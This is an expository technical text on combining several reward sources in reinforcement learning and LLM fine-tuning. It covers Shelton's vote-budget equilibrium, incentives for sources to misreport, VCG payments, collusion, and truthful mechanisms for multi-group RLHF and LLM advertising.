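1. Start with each source's effort equal to its importances and its vote equal to its preferred policy.
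2. For each source, hold the other votes fixed and find the efforts and votes that maximise its estimated return. A formula gives the votes, and small gradient steps improve the efforts.
3. Replace all the old votes at once. If they are changing by more than they did in the previous round, move only halfway, which damps oscillation.
4. Repeat until the votes settle.

### Deliveries and one-way doors

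Shelton tested the method on two simulated problems. In the first, the learner collects cargo at one place and delivers it to three others. From a central state it can move to any of the four places. Each delivery place has its own source, which gives a reward of 1 when cargo arrives there. The learner can't observe whether it is carrying anything and has no memory, so it has to choose at random in the central state.

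After 300 rounds of 200 steps, the learner had correctly learned each source's preferred policy, which was to choose randomly between the loading place and that source's own delivery place. The votes heavily favoured deliveries, to counteract the other sources, and the resulting policy was roughly uniform over the four moves. When Shelton removed one source, the learner recomputed the votes and changed its policy without further training.

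In equilibrium, each source puts a quarter of its vote on loading and three-quarters on its own delivery, so the learner makes each move a quarter of the time. If the learner returns to the centre after every trip, it carries cargo on a quarter of its trips, and each source receives a delivery on 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of them. With only two sources left, the learner makes each move they care about a third of the time.

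That is a poor result for all three. If the learner simply averaged their preferred policies, it would load half the time and visit each delivery place a sixth of the time, so each source would receive a delivery on 1/12 of the trips, a third more than in equilibrium. Loading helps every source, and each leaves some of it to the others. Economists would recognise the underfunding of a public good. (These calculations, and those for this problem below, follow from Shelton's formulas and are not in his paper.)

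The second problem has two loops that meet in a central state. One source rewards the learner for passing through a one-way door on the left loop, and the other for passing through a door on the right. After going through a door, the learner has to travel around the rest of the loop to return to the centre. Each move goes in the wrong direction with probability 0.1. This time Shelton ran 1,000 rounds of 100 steps.

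The sources disagreed about which way to go between the two doors, but agreed that the learner should return to the centre after passing either one. Both put most of their votes on the central state, which mattered to each of them. The learner came to pick a direction at random there and then go quickly around the chosen loop. When one source left, the learner adopted the other's preferred policy.

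Averaging the preferred policies works badly here, because the learner would move at random everywhere between the doors and spend most of its time near the centre. Shelton also rejects adding up the rewards, because a learner that maximizes the sum can circle one loop forever and never collect reward from the other source. The objection is about fairness, since alternating between two equally long loops yields no more total reward than staying on one.

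Both experiments depend on returns that the divergence formula can describe. The formula has one preferred policy per source, and Shelton notes that this fails if the learner in the delivery problem gets one bit of memory, because it could use 1 to mean "carrying cargo" and 0 to mean "empty", or the reverse. Both codes work equally well, but the formula can't represent two separate best policies. A year later, in *Importance Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Objectives*, Shelton (2001) estimated returns by reweighting recorded experience by how likely a new policy would have been to produce it. This estimates the return of every policy without assuming a model of the environment, and he used it to balance the goals of an automated market-maker, a program that quotes prices at which it will buy and sell.

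### Does the search reach an equilibrium?

Shelton reports that the algorithm consistently settled on the same solutions, but he does not prove that an equilibrium always exists or that the search finds one. A standard theorem published by Gérard Debreu in 1952 guarantees that an equilibrium exists if payoffs vary continuously with the players' choices and are single-peaked in each player's own choice. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) uses this theorem for averaged votes on a single issue. Either condition may fail when there are several states.

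Continuity is the more serious problem. Suppose two sources disagree in one state, and only the first has a preference in another. The second source spends its whole budget on the disputed state. The first can then control the other state with any positive share of its budget, however small, so it always does better by spending a little less there. At zero it loses control, because the policy formula divides zero by zero. The first source therefore has no best response, and there is no exact equilibrium. The same problem arises in a state where the sources agree, since each does better if the other spends the votes there. In practice the learner can stop when the share is tiny, because the remaining gain is negligible. This resembles what happened on the agreed parts of the two loops.

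Single-peakedness can fail because a source that votes for the wrong action in two states may do better by putting all its effort into either state than by splitting it evenly. This failure does less harm because it disappears once the source votes as well as it can within each state.

The search also uses a shortcut that can make it stop before reaching an equilibrium. The formula for the best vote sometimes gives negative numbers, and Shelton sets these to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. With three or more actions, the result is not exactly a best response. In the delivery problem, votes calculated this way can stop changing when the learner loads on 35% of its trips and makes each delivery trip 22% of the time, even though any source could do better by voting less for loading.

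### With one state and two actions, honesty is safe

Shelton says the algorithm ensures that "no source could do better by 'lying' about its true reward function", because it already gives each source its best votes. This is true in the simplest case. With only one state, every source spends its whole budget there, and the policy is the plain average of the votes. If there are two actions, the policy is just the probability of the first action, and each source wants that probability as close as possible to some ideal.

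The votes then work like the reports in Wu and colleagues' game between influencers. Each source votes 0 or 1, unless a vote in between brings the average to its ideal. Suppose three sources have ideals of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. In equilibrium, the first votes 0, the second votes 0.8 and the third votes 1, so the policy is 0.6.

Renault and Trannoy prove that the equilibrium outcome is unique and equals a median. With $n$ equally weighted voters, it is the median of their ideals and the fixed points $1/n, 2/n, \dots, (n-1)/n$. In the example, the median of 0.2, 1/3, 0.6, 2/3 and 0.9 is 0.6. In *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, Renault and Trannoy (2011) point out that this median resembles Moulin's medians, which are strategyproof. The learner does all the strategic voting, so a source can safely report its true ideal.

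The fixed points also give a minority some protection. If the ideals are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, an ordinary median would be 0.8, but here the result is 2/3 because the first source's vote of 0 lowers the average. When the average ideal in a large population is 0.5, the outcome can be up to about 0.2 away from it, as Renault and Trannoy show, whereas a median can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

They also discuss taxes that work like an average vote, because taxpayers decide where their own share goes. French firms can divide their training tax among several schools, but typically give it all to one, as the theory predicts. They also cite an experiment by Marchese and Montefiori that found less misreporting than the theory predicts, with results between the honest average and the strategic equilibrium. When people vote for themselves, those who understand the rule can take advantage of those who don't.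 Shelton's learner removes that advantage by calculating everyone's votes for them equally well.

### Pretending not to need the cargo

The claim fails even in Shelton's own delivery problem, which has four actions but only one state that matters. Suppose one source starts rewarding every visit to its delivery place, whether or not the learner brings cargo. Loading no longer increases the reward from that source, so the learner puts the source's whole vote on visits. This leaves too little loading for the other two sources, so the learner raises the share of each one's vote that goes to loading from a quarter to a third.

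The lie works only because the learner recomputes the other votes. If those votes stayed the same, the liar's deliveries would fall from 1/16 of the trips to 1/18, because it would get more visits but too many of them would be without cargo. With the recomputed votes, its deliveries rise to 2/27 of the trips, almost a fifth more than if it were honest. The table gives the share of trips on which each source receives a delivery.

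| Sources that lie | Share of trips spent loading | Each liar | Each honest source | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | – | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| One | 22.2% | 7.4% | 4.9% | 17.3% |
| Two | 16.7% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 13.9% |
| Three | 0% | 0% | – | 0% |

A second source also gains by lying, since its deliveries rise from 4.9% to 5.6%. The third does not, because if it lied too, no source would vote for loading. So the sources could settle into an equilibrium in which two lie and only the third votes for loading. Total deliveries are then about a quarter lower than if every source were honest, and little more than half of the best possible 25%.

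### Moving effort between states

A source can also gain by lying when there are only two actions, if there is more than one state. Suppose two sources want opposite actions in each of two states. Source 2 finds the states equally important, while source 1 gives them importances of 0.753 and 0.247. Each source always votes for the action it wants, so the probability of that action in a state is the source's share of the total effort there. A source's payoff is the expected log-probability of the action it wants, weighted by importance.

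The following figures are a new calculation from Shelton's model, using natural logarithms. With honest reports, source 1 spends 0.70 of its budget on state 1, and source 2 spends 0.572 of its budget there. The learner then takes source 1's action 55.0% of the time in state 1 and 41.2% of the time in state 2. If source 1 instead reports an importance of 0.694 for state 1, the budget shares spent on state 1 become 0.65 and 0.552, and the learner takes source 1's action 54.1% of the time in state 1 and 43.9% in state 2. Source 1 loses a little influence in the state it cares about most and gains more in the other.

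| Reported importance of state 1 (source 1, source 2) | Efforts on state 1 | Source 1's true payoff | Source 2's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.753, 0.5 (both honest) | 0.700, 0.572 | −0.6687 | −0.6652 |
| 0.694, 0.5 (source 1 lies) | 0.650, 0.552 | −0.6665 | −0.6778 |
| 0.711, 0.542 (both lie) | 0.673, 0.588 | −0.6742 | −0.6736 |

Source 1's gain is tiny, and source 2 loses about six times as much, but the gain contradicts the claim that no lie can help. Source 1's change of effort would have lowered its payoff to −0.6726 if source 2's votes had stayed the same. The lie helps source 1 because source 2 responds by moving some of its effort out of state 1, the state source 1 cares about most.

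Source 2 can lie too. If both sources keep adjusting their reports until neither can gain, they reach the last row, where both are worse off than if both had been honest. Source 1 still can't gain by reporting honestly while source 2 keeps lying.

### An equilibrium in votes is not an equilibrium in reports

Shelton's argument wrongly treats the other sources' votes as fixed. In an equilibrium in votes, no source can gain by changing its own votes while everyone else's stay the same. But the sources choose only their reports, and the learner uses every report to calculate everyone's votes. A false report therefore gives the liar worse votes than the truth would have, and it also changes how the others vote in response.

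Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study this situation with a separate program acting for each user. The programs play a game repeatedly, each optimizing for the preferences its user entered. The users are playing a second game, the "meta-game", in which each chooses what preferences to enter. Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game manipulation-free if honest entries are a Nash equilibrium, and show that often they are not.

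One of their examples has two firms that sell the same product. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity they produce, and each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit. If both firms enter the true cost, their programs settle on producing 1/6 each, for a profit of 1/36 per firm. If only the first firm enters 3/8 instead, its program produces more than its true cost justifies, but the other program cuts back, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. When both lie optimally, they enter 2/5, produce 1/5 each and earn only 1/50. As with the two lying reward sources, both would have done better if both had been honest.

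Their results hold however the programs reach equilibrium, including when a black box computes one from the entered preferences, as Shelton's learner tries to do. So even if the learner got better at finding the equilibrium, a source could still do worse by reporting honestly than by misreporting.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, explain why such opportunities are so common. They prove that in almost every game where each player chooses from a continuous range, a player can gain by pursuing some slightly distorted version of its real payoff, provided the others respond to the distortion. At an equilibrium, a player's action is already the best it can do, so a small change in that action barely affects its payoff, while the other players' response usually has a much larger effect.

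The two-state example follows this pattern. If source 1 reports 0.742 instead of 0.753, its effort on state 1 falls by about 0.01. This change alone lowers source 1's utility by 0.0002, but source 2's response raises it by about 0.0011. Slightly exaggerating the importance of state 1 would instead hurt source 1. If both sources cared equally about the two states, a small lie in either direction would not help.

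The theorem by Heifetz and colleagues doesn't cover equilibria in which players choose the most extreme options available to them, because a slight distortion may then leave their behaviour unchanged. This helps explain why the median was safe. With ideals of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the first and third sources already vote 0 and 1, and small lies don't change those votes. The second source could change its vote, but it already gets its ideal.

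Honesty can also be safe with several issues if preferences have the right form. *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) studies donors who divide money among charities and have Leontief preferences, which means that each donor cares only about the charity that receives the least relative to how much the donor wants it to have. The paper's rule distributes everyone's donations so that no group of donors would want to redistribute theirs. The rule is efficient and group-strategyproof, so donors can't gain by lying, alone or together. Donors can reach the same distribution by repeatedly adjusting their spending in response to one another.

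The delivery problem shows how much depends on this assumption. If each source cared only about the less frequent of loading and visits to its own delivery place, the uniform policy would be efficient, because the four shares cannot all exceed a quarter. But a source's actual deliveries depend on the product of the two shares, so it can accept less loading in return for more visits, and it can exploit this trade-off by misreporting.

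### The running example and a later voting scheme

To apply Shelton's rule to the running example, we can treat politics and tone as two states with two actions each. As under fixed-sum scaling, A's importances are 0.75 and 0.25, and B's and C's are 2/3 and 1/3. This simplifies the method, because the divergence formula wouldn't exactly fit the example's straight-line returns. In equilibrium, A spends its whole budget on politics, while B and C each spend half on politics and half on tone. On politics, A's full vote balances the two half votes from B and C. On tone, B's half vote balances C's. The resulting policy is (0, 0), which gives every source 0, while the welfare-maximising policy gives a total of 2.

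If A's true value on politics were 50, its votes would stay the same, because it already puts its whole budget on politics. The total would still be 0, which is better than the −45 that a majority vote gives and far below the best possible 47. C can gain slightly by reporting that the two issues are equally important. The policy then moves to about (0.07, −0.17), which raises C's return from 0 to 0.02 and lowers the total to −0.25.

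Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, found similar weaknesses in a scheme they call Nash voting. The sources are moral theories, such as utilitarianism, and each has a credence, the designer's degree of belief in it. At every step, each theory votes for or against each available action, and the learner takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. Each theory's votes come out of a budget that has to last the whole episode, and its policy for spending that budget is trained by reinforcement learning against the other theories' policies.

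A theory with little at stake has no reason to save its votes, so a theory with more at stake doesn't necessarily get more influence. A compromise that is nobody's first choice may also lose, because a theory that only slightly prefers another action can spend its entire budget on it. Ecoffet and Lehman often had trouble reaching a stable equilibrium, and they say it may be impossible in some cases. Deducting the square of each vote from the budget, which economists usually recommend, made training less stable than deducting its absolute value. Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest that a theory might learn to create high-stakes situations for its rivals to make them use up their votes, but they didn't test this.

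They attribute the problems with stakes and compromise to tactical voting, which their alternative removes. The learner estimates how much each theory expects to gain from each action, then applies variance scaling to these estimates, measuring their variation over the states it encounters. A moral theory can't misreport its preferences because the designer wrote its reward function, but a person who supplies rewards can. C showed how such a person could gain by misreporting under variance scaling.

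## Charging sources for their influence

Votes from a fixed budget have no use except to influence the learner, so a source has no reason to leave any unspent. Money has other uses, so a source that has to pay to change the policy will consider whether the change is worth the price.

Suppose each source can express its return in money and cares about that return minus whatever it pays. The learner maximises the sum of the reported returns, then charges each source for the loss that its presence causes the others. This is the VCG payment, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. If the learner chooses policy $\pi$, source $i$ pays

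$$p_i = \max_{\pi'} \sum_{j \ne i} \hat J_j(\pi') \;-\; \sum_{j \ne i} \hat J_j(\pi).$$

The first term is the best total the other sources could get without source $i$, and the second is the total they get with it, both according to their own reports. If the sources report honestly in the running example, the learner picks (−1, +1) and the payments are as follows.

| Source | Others' best total without it | Others' total at (−1, +1) | Payment | Return minus payment |
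|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

B pays because its report lowers the combined return of A and C by 2. If only A and C had reported, the learner would have chosen +1 on politics. C pays for the same reason. A pays nothing because B and C get the same combined return whether or not A reports.

A's lie about politics no longer works. Reporting 5 instead of 3 still switches the policy to (+1, +1) and raises A's return by 6, but B and C now get a total of −4 instead of 4, so A pays 8 and ends up 2 worse off. C's lie about tone also fails, because it raises C's return by 2 and its payment by 4.

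The price depends on what the others report, so A would pay 8 whether it reported 5 or 500. Paying would benefit A only if its true value on politics were above 4, which is also when the switch raises total welfare. If A's true value were 50, honest reports would lead to (+1, +1) and a total return of 47, compared with −45 under a majority vote and 0 under the vote budget. A would also have no reason to understate its value, since a lower report wouldn't reduce the price.

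The same charge deters the source that destroyed nearly all the welfare of ten others by overstating a feature nobody valued. The misreport gained that source 0.01, but the charge for it would be 0.9999.

### Why no other report does better

The proof takes one substitution. Source $i$'s net payoff is its true return minus its payment, or

$$u_i = \Big[J_i(\pi) + \sum_{j \ne i} \hat J_j(\pi)\Big] - \max_{\pi'} \sum_{j \ne i} \hat J_j(\pi').$$

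Source $i$'s report has no effect on the last term, so the source can change its payoff only by changing the policy in the brackets. If it reports the truth, the learner chooses the policy that maximises the bracketed expression. No other report can do better, whatever the other sources report, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

This argument doesn't depend on which policies are available or what form the returns take. Unlike the median, VCG payments don't require issues that the learner can settle separately. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to them either, because it assumes that voters may rank the outcomes in any order. Here an outcome includes a payment, and every source prefers to pay less, so the sources can't hold every possible ranking.

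An honest source also does at least as well as it would by staying away. The learner can still choose the policy it would have chosen without the source, at no charge to the source, and an honest report leads to an outcome at least as good for the source after any charge. C ends up with −1 after paying, compared with the −3 it would get by staying away, because the learner would then choose (+1, +1).

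### Unequal wealth and leftover money

Measuring returns in money gives them a common unit, which Shelton thought was missing. But a source's dollar values depend on its wealth as well as its preferences. Suppose A is rich, and a dollar matters half as much to A as to B or C. In dollars, A's values become (6, 2) while the others' stay the same. The learner then chooses (+1, +1), and A pays \$8 for a change on politics that it values at \$12. Every source has reported honestly, but total welfare in the original units has fallen from 2 to 0. The learner made the same switch when A reported its rewards in a smaller unit, but here the designer can't call it a mistake about units.

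The proof also assumes that a source can pay what it owes. If A valued politics at 50 but had only 5 to spend, it couldn't afford the 8 it would owe. A reward source that is a program may have no money, or no use for any. The designer could hand out tokens, but a source will save tokens only if it can later spend them on something else it wants. If the tokens are good only for this learner and expire when training ends, they work the same way as the voting budget.

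Someone also has to receive the 4 that B and C pay in total. Sharing it equally among the three sources gives A a new reason to lie. If A reports 3.9 on politics, it still loses the issue, but B and C now owe 3.8 each, so A's share of the refund rises from 1.33 to 2.53. A refund adds no reason to lie if it depends only on what the other sources report. Refunds of that kind can't always add up to exactly the amount collected, as Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s for welfare-maximising rules when preferences are unrestricted.

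The developer could keep the money, but it would then profit from disagreement and could invent a fourth source that reports 0.9 on politics. The policy would stay the same, the invented source would owe nothing, and B and C would again owe 3.8 each. The sources therefore have to trust the developer, or an auditor has to check where the reports come from.

### Exaggerating together

VCG payments protect against a source that lies alone, but two sources can lower their payments by lying together. Suppose B and C both report −10 on politics instead of −2. The policy stays the same, but the reports of A and C now add up to −7, so the learner would choose −1 even without B. B's payment falls from 2 to 0, and so does C's.

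In this case B and C only deprive the developer of revenue. But if A's true value on politics is 50, honest reports would lead the learner to choose what A wants, and total welfare would be 47. If B and C each report −100 instead, the learner picks −1 and total welfare falls to −45. Neither owes anything, because the other's report alone would have been enough to outweigh A's.

Under the median, each vote trader did best by breaking its promise, but charging sources doesn't give that protection against vote trading. While C reports −100, B pays nothing and gets its favourite policy, so it can't gain by reporting truthfully. The same holds for C, and A would have to pay 400 to win an issue worth 100 to it, so the false reports are a Nash equilibrium. The agreement is risky only if one partner fails to join in, because B would owe 96 if it reported −100 while C was honest.

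One source can do the same with two accounts. If A sends two reports of +10 on politics under different names, the sum is +16 and A wins. Neither account owes anything, because the other would have won the issue without it. As with rescaling, the designer has to know which source sent each report.

### Fine-tuning one model for several groups

Kleine Buening and colleagues note that several recent papers add payments to RLHF, often by extending VCG. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024; NeurIPS 2025) describes a platform that fine-tunes one language model for several groups that share the training cost, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals of a city. Group $i$ reports a reward function $\hat r_i$ and its number of members $w_i$, and can misreport either.

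The platform maximises the weighted sum of expected rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The most common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the objective

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\big[\hat r_i(x)\big] - \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is a reply and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy then has the same closed form as in standard RLHF:

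$$\pi(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(x) \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i w_i\, \hat r_i(x)\Big),$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The payment needs one change, because the platform is no longer maximising just a sum of returns. Let $W_{-i}(\pi)$ be the objective without group $i$'s reward but with the penalty. Group $i$ pays

$$p_i = \max_{\pi'} W_{-i}(\pi') - W_{-i}(\pi).$$

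The penalty works like the return of an extra participant that can't lie, so the earlier proof still applies. Sun and colleagues show that reporting both rewards and group size honestly is then a dominant strategy. Payments are never negative, and no honest group ends up below zero because the rewards in their model are non-negative.

With the Kullback–Leibler penalty, the payment simplifies. Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policy that the platform would have trained without group $i$. Substituting the closed form gives $W_{-i}(\pi) = \lambda \log Z_{-i} - \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{-i})$. This is largest when $\pi = \pi_{-i}$, so

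$$p_i = \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{-i}).$$

A group therefore pays in proportion to how far it has moved the policy. (This formula and the next two worked examples follow from Sun and colleagues' definitions but are not in their paper.)

In the running example, suppose the reference model chooses at random on both issues and $\lambda$ is 1. The policy is then about (−0.76, +0.76). A now pays 0.92, B pays 1.85 and C pays 1.65, because each moves the policy. If A reports 5 on politics, its return rises by 4.6 and its payment by 6.1.

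Without payments, the penalty gives sources more reason to lie than they had under the plain sum. B had nothing to gain by lying under the plain sum when the others were honest. With the penalty, the learner stops short of B's favourite policy, so B can raise its return from 2.28 to 2.69 by reporting −3 on politics instead of −2.

### Lies that survive normalisation

Sun and colleagues stop groups from simply inflating their rewards by requiring each group's rewards to be non-negative and either to add up to 1 over all replies or to have a maximum of 1. A group can still gain by lying. Suppose there are two replies, which the reference model gives equally often, and two groups of one member each. Group 1's true rewards are 1 and 0.5, group 2 reports 0.5 and 1, and $\lambda$ is again 1. If group 1 reports honestly, the model gives each reply half the time. If it reports 1 and 0 instead, the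 model gives group 1's favourite reply 62% of the time.

| Group 1's report | Expected reward | Payment | Reward minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5), the truth | 0.750 | 0.031 | 0.719 |
| (1, 0) | 0.811 | 0.122 | 0.689 |

The lie gains group 1 about 0.06 if there are no payments and costs it 0.03 if there are.

Sun and colleagues prove that a lie of this kind always helps a group, whatever the other groups report, if payments are zero, the group isn't indifferent between all replies, and even its least favourite reply has a reward above zero. The group only has to report a lower reward for that reply and, if the rewards must sum to 1, add the difference to the reward for its favourite. The theorem assumes that the trained model gives every reply some positive probability, and it covers a family of penalties besides the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

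If the group's least favourite reply already has a reward of zero, the group can't report a lower one. For this case, Sun and colleagues calculate how small changes in the report affect the group's return when the penalty is smooth and strongly convex. Some small change raises the return unless a certain expression is zero for every reply. They argue that the expression will rarely be zero for every reply, but they don't prove that the group can always gain by misreporting.

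Sun and colleagues show that there is little room for another truthful payment rule that charges the groups less. For penalties under which the trained model changes continuously with the reports, including Kullback–Leibler, any other truthful payment equals theirs plus an amount that the group's own report can't affect. If payments can never be negative, that amount can't be negative either. And if honest groups must never end up below zero, in some cases the amount has to be almost zero.

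Their formula works because the objective is a sum, so the platform can remove one group's term. It doesn't apply to rules that maximize the reward of the worst-off group, such as MaxMin-RLHF. For these, payments can make truthful reporting optimal only if the rule satisfies a condition called cycle monotonicity. In the simplest case, a group may have either of two preferences, and reporting each one leads to a different policy. The total value of the two policies, each judged by the preference that leads to it, must not rise if the policies are swapped. Otherwise, whatever the difference in price, a group with at least one of the preferences would gain by reporting the other. The full condition extends this to longer cycles of preferences, and Sun and colleagues note that it is hard to check.

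### Noisy rewards and the cost of a bill

A platform never knows rewards exactly, and may, for instance, estimate them from a sample of replies. Sun and colleagues prove that if the reward the platform uses for each reply is within $\varepsilon$ of what the group reported, group $i$ can gain at most $2w_i\varepsilon$ in expectation by misreporting its rewards. The factor of 2 arises because the error can make one policy look better by $\varepsilon$ per member and another look worse by the same amount. If a group has five members, errors are at most 0.02 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.2, while the model could be worth as much as 5 to the group.

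The bound requires the error to be small for every possible reply. This is hard to satisfy because a reward model may be badly wrong about unusual replies absent from its training data, and training favours replies whose rewards are too high.

Calculating the payments also takes a lot of computation. To find out what would have happened without a group, the platform has to train another model, so with three groups it trains four models in total. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The first compares the final model only with versions saved during its own training. This requires no extra training, but those versions depend on every group's report, so honesty is no longer strictly guaranteed to be optimal. The second trains the comparison models but stops early. A group's own report still can't affect its comparison model, so honesty remains optimal, but the payment may be negative if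 the final model serves the other groups better than the unfinished one does.

Sun and colleagues ran their experiments on versions of Llama-2 7B, a 2023 language model. In one task, one group wants harmless answers and the other wants funny ones. In another, one group wants faithful summaries of Reddit posts and the other wants high-quality ones. To save computation, they trained one model per reward, blended the models' weights in different proportions, and let the platform choose among the blends. A group could lie by overstating its size or by subtracting part of the other group's rewards from its own. Either lie could get the group a model it valued more, but in every case its payment rose by at least as much.

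Another simulation used published scores for models trained on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The group that wanted helpfulness had four members, the harmlessness group had five and the humour group had three. The helpfulness group overstated its size.

| Reported size, as a multiple of the truth | Value of the model to group 1 | Value minus payment | Total value to all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
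| 1 | 1.05 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 2 | 3.54 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 3 | 4.00 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

If group 1 triples its reported size, it gets the model it likes best, worth 4.00 to it, but pays 6.51, the value the other two groups could have had without it. Overstating its size by half makes no difference because the platform chooses the same model as it would for a truthful report.

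Sun and colleagues also drew 100,000 random cases with five groups and ten possible replies. With the largest shift of reward from the least to the most preferred reply, the lying group gained an average of 0.018 before payment but lost an average of 0.0056 after payment.

These results are good evidence that sources gain from simple lies when nobody charges them for influence. They are weaker evidence about the payments, because a platform that picks the best of a few models can solve its problem exactly, and the theorem then guarantees the outcome. The results also don't come from companies or people who had to decide what to report.

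### Advertisers who share one reply

VCG payments can fail to make honesty the best strategy if the learner doesn't find the best policy. Suppose training on honest reports stops at (−1, −1) in the running example. B still owes 2 and ends up with −1, whereas it would have had 1 at (−1, +1). B would therefore gain from any false report that led training to the better policy. If the others are honest, such a lie can help B only by raising total welfare, because B's net payoff is the total minus a fixed amount. But B now has to predict how training will go to choose its best report, instead of simply reporting the truth.

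*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) avoids this problem for advertisers who want to influence a chatbot's answer. In its example, a user asks how to learn an instrument online, and one advertiser sells music lessons while the other sells instruments. The platform wants a reply that both advertisers value and that still resembles what the reference model would have written. Dütting and colleagues had earlier designed an auction that sold replies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An advertiser could pay for a sentence about cheap flights and then lose the bid for the word where its name would have gone.

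Their mechanism, MOSAIC, sells the whole reply:

1. A language model writes $M$ candidate replies. Its prompt can include a short factual description of each advertiser.
2. Each advertiser reports its reward for each candidate.
3. The platform draws one candidate at random. The weights correct for the way the candidates were written, so that as $M$ grows, the result approaches the closed-form policy.

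Soumalias and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for any number of candidates. They use a payment formula based on work by Jean-Charles Rochet and present it as an alternative to VCG. Under it, an honest advertiser's expected net payoff is

$$\tau \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{-i}}\big[e^{r_i(y)/\tau}\big],$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty and $\pi_{-i}$ is the distribution over the candidates if the advertiser had not taken part. This is also the VCG payoff in a smaller problem, in which the $M$ candidates are the only possible replies. The platform can solve that problem exactly, so the VCG proof holds even when the candidates are poor.

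The proof assumes a fixed set of candidates, but an advertiser's description affects which candidates the model writes. An advertiser could therefore report its rewards honestly and still gain from a misleading description. Soumalias and colleagues want the descriptions to be accurate and easy to verify, much like the text that companies supply to search engines.

Advertisers may end up worse off than if they had received and paid nothing, as C did when it paid 2 and was left with −1. This can happen because all advertisers share one reply, so an advertiser that stays out is still affected by the reply the others get. Soumalias and colleagues explain that no truthful mechanism that converges to the best policy can prevent such losses in every case. They do guarantee that an advertiser with no interest in any candidate pays nothing, and that one with non-negative rewards for all of them doesn't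 lose in expectation.

They tested MOSAIC with two advertisers and a Llama-2 model on 1,250 cases (50 questions with 25 random seeds each). Four candidates written with the descriptions came closer to the ideal policy than twenty written without them. With twenty candidates that used the descriptions, the mechanism nearly matched an estimate of the ideal. Without descriptions, the replies rarely mentioned the advertisers, and generating more candidates didn't help the advertisers. On average, advertisers gained from taking part, and the platform earned revenue even with only two bidders per reply.

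The divergence formula would let a platform charge even a lone advertiser for moving the reply away from what the reference model would have written.

Advertising suits VCG payments unusually well, since advertisers have money and already pay for influence. In the experiments, though, an advertiser's reward was the logarithm of how many times more likely a reply was under its own model than under the reference model, and nobody showed that this tracks what an advertiser would pay. The user doesn't bid, so only the penalty protects the user's interests, and the platform that sets the penalty's strength also collects the revenue.

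### Sources who expect to be paid

People who are paid to label training data are unlikely to agree to pay the developer. The developer could instead pay each of them a fixed wage and deduct the VCG payment from it, since a fixed wage doesn't change which report is best for them. In the running example, a wage of 2 per source would cover every source's VCG payment. The developer would pay 6 in wages and recover 4 in VCG payments.

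With many labelers, the payments might not be worth calculating. Suppose a developer averages the rewards of 1,000 labelers and uses a penalty of strength 1. If a labeler's rewards have a standard deviation of 1 across the model's replies, the divergence formula gives a payment of about 0.0005. The labeler would gain about 0.001 before payment by doubling its reported rewards. Both amounts are tiny compared with the cost of training 1,000 comparison models. Charging makes more sense for a few large groups, which also have more to gain by lying.

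In the scheme that Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) design in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, each labeler assigns probabilities to a list of possible answers to show how much they like each one. The learner combines these opinions into one. A labeler's utility depends on how far the combined opinion is from their own and on a cost that the designer attaches to giving feedback. Park and colleagues choose the cost so that honest reporting is optimal, and show that their way of combining opinions maximises social welfare.

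This requires more from a labeler than a comparison does, but it needs no formula linking rewards to answers. It also assumes that labelers care about the combined opinion itself. In Sun and colleagues' model, a group instead cares about the replies the trained model will give, which can change with the strength of the penalty even when everyone's opinions stay the same.

Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) return to ordinary comparisons in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, accepted at AISTATS 2026. They study how to share out a burden. For example, an electricity grid operator needs households to shift some of their heating or laundry, and each household knows which changes would bother it more but can't put a price on them.

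Here the operator pays the households. Each household's VCG payment is the cost the others would bear without it, minus the cost they bear with it. If one household can do a job at a cost of 2 and another at a cost of 5, the first does it and receives 5. It would also receive 5 if it claimed a cost of 4. As printed, the paper's formula also allows the absent household to do the work in the comparison, so the payment could never be positive. This doesn't affect the incentive to report honestly, but the guarantee that honest households won't lose money holds only if the household is left out of the comparison. The operator spends more than the job costs, and Landolt and colleagues name the lack of a balanced budget as a weakness their mechanism inherits from VCG.

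The mechanism asks each household $K$ questions of the form "would you prefer this change or that one?" It chooses the questions to reveal as much as possible about the $d$ numbers that describe the household's costs. About $d^2/2$ different questions are enough, and the operator can repeat them. It fits the costs with the Bradley–Terry formula and then applies VCG to the estimates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a household can gain no more by lying than an amount of order

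$$d\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{K}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors in $K$. An honest household can lose no more than this either.

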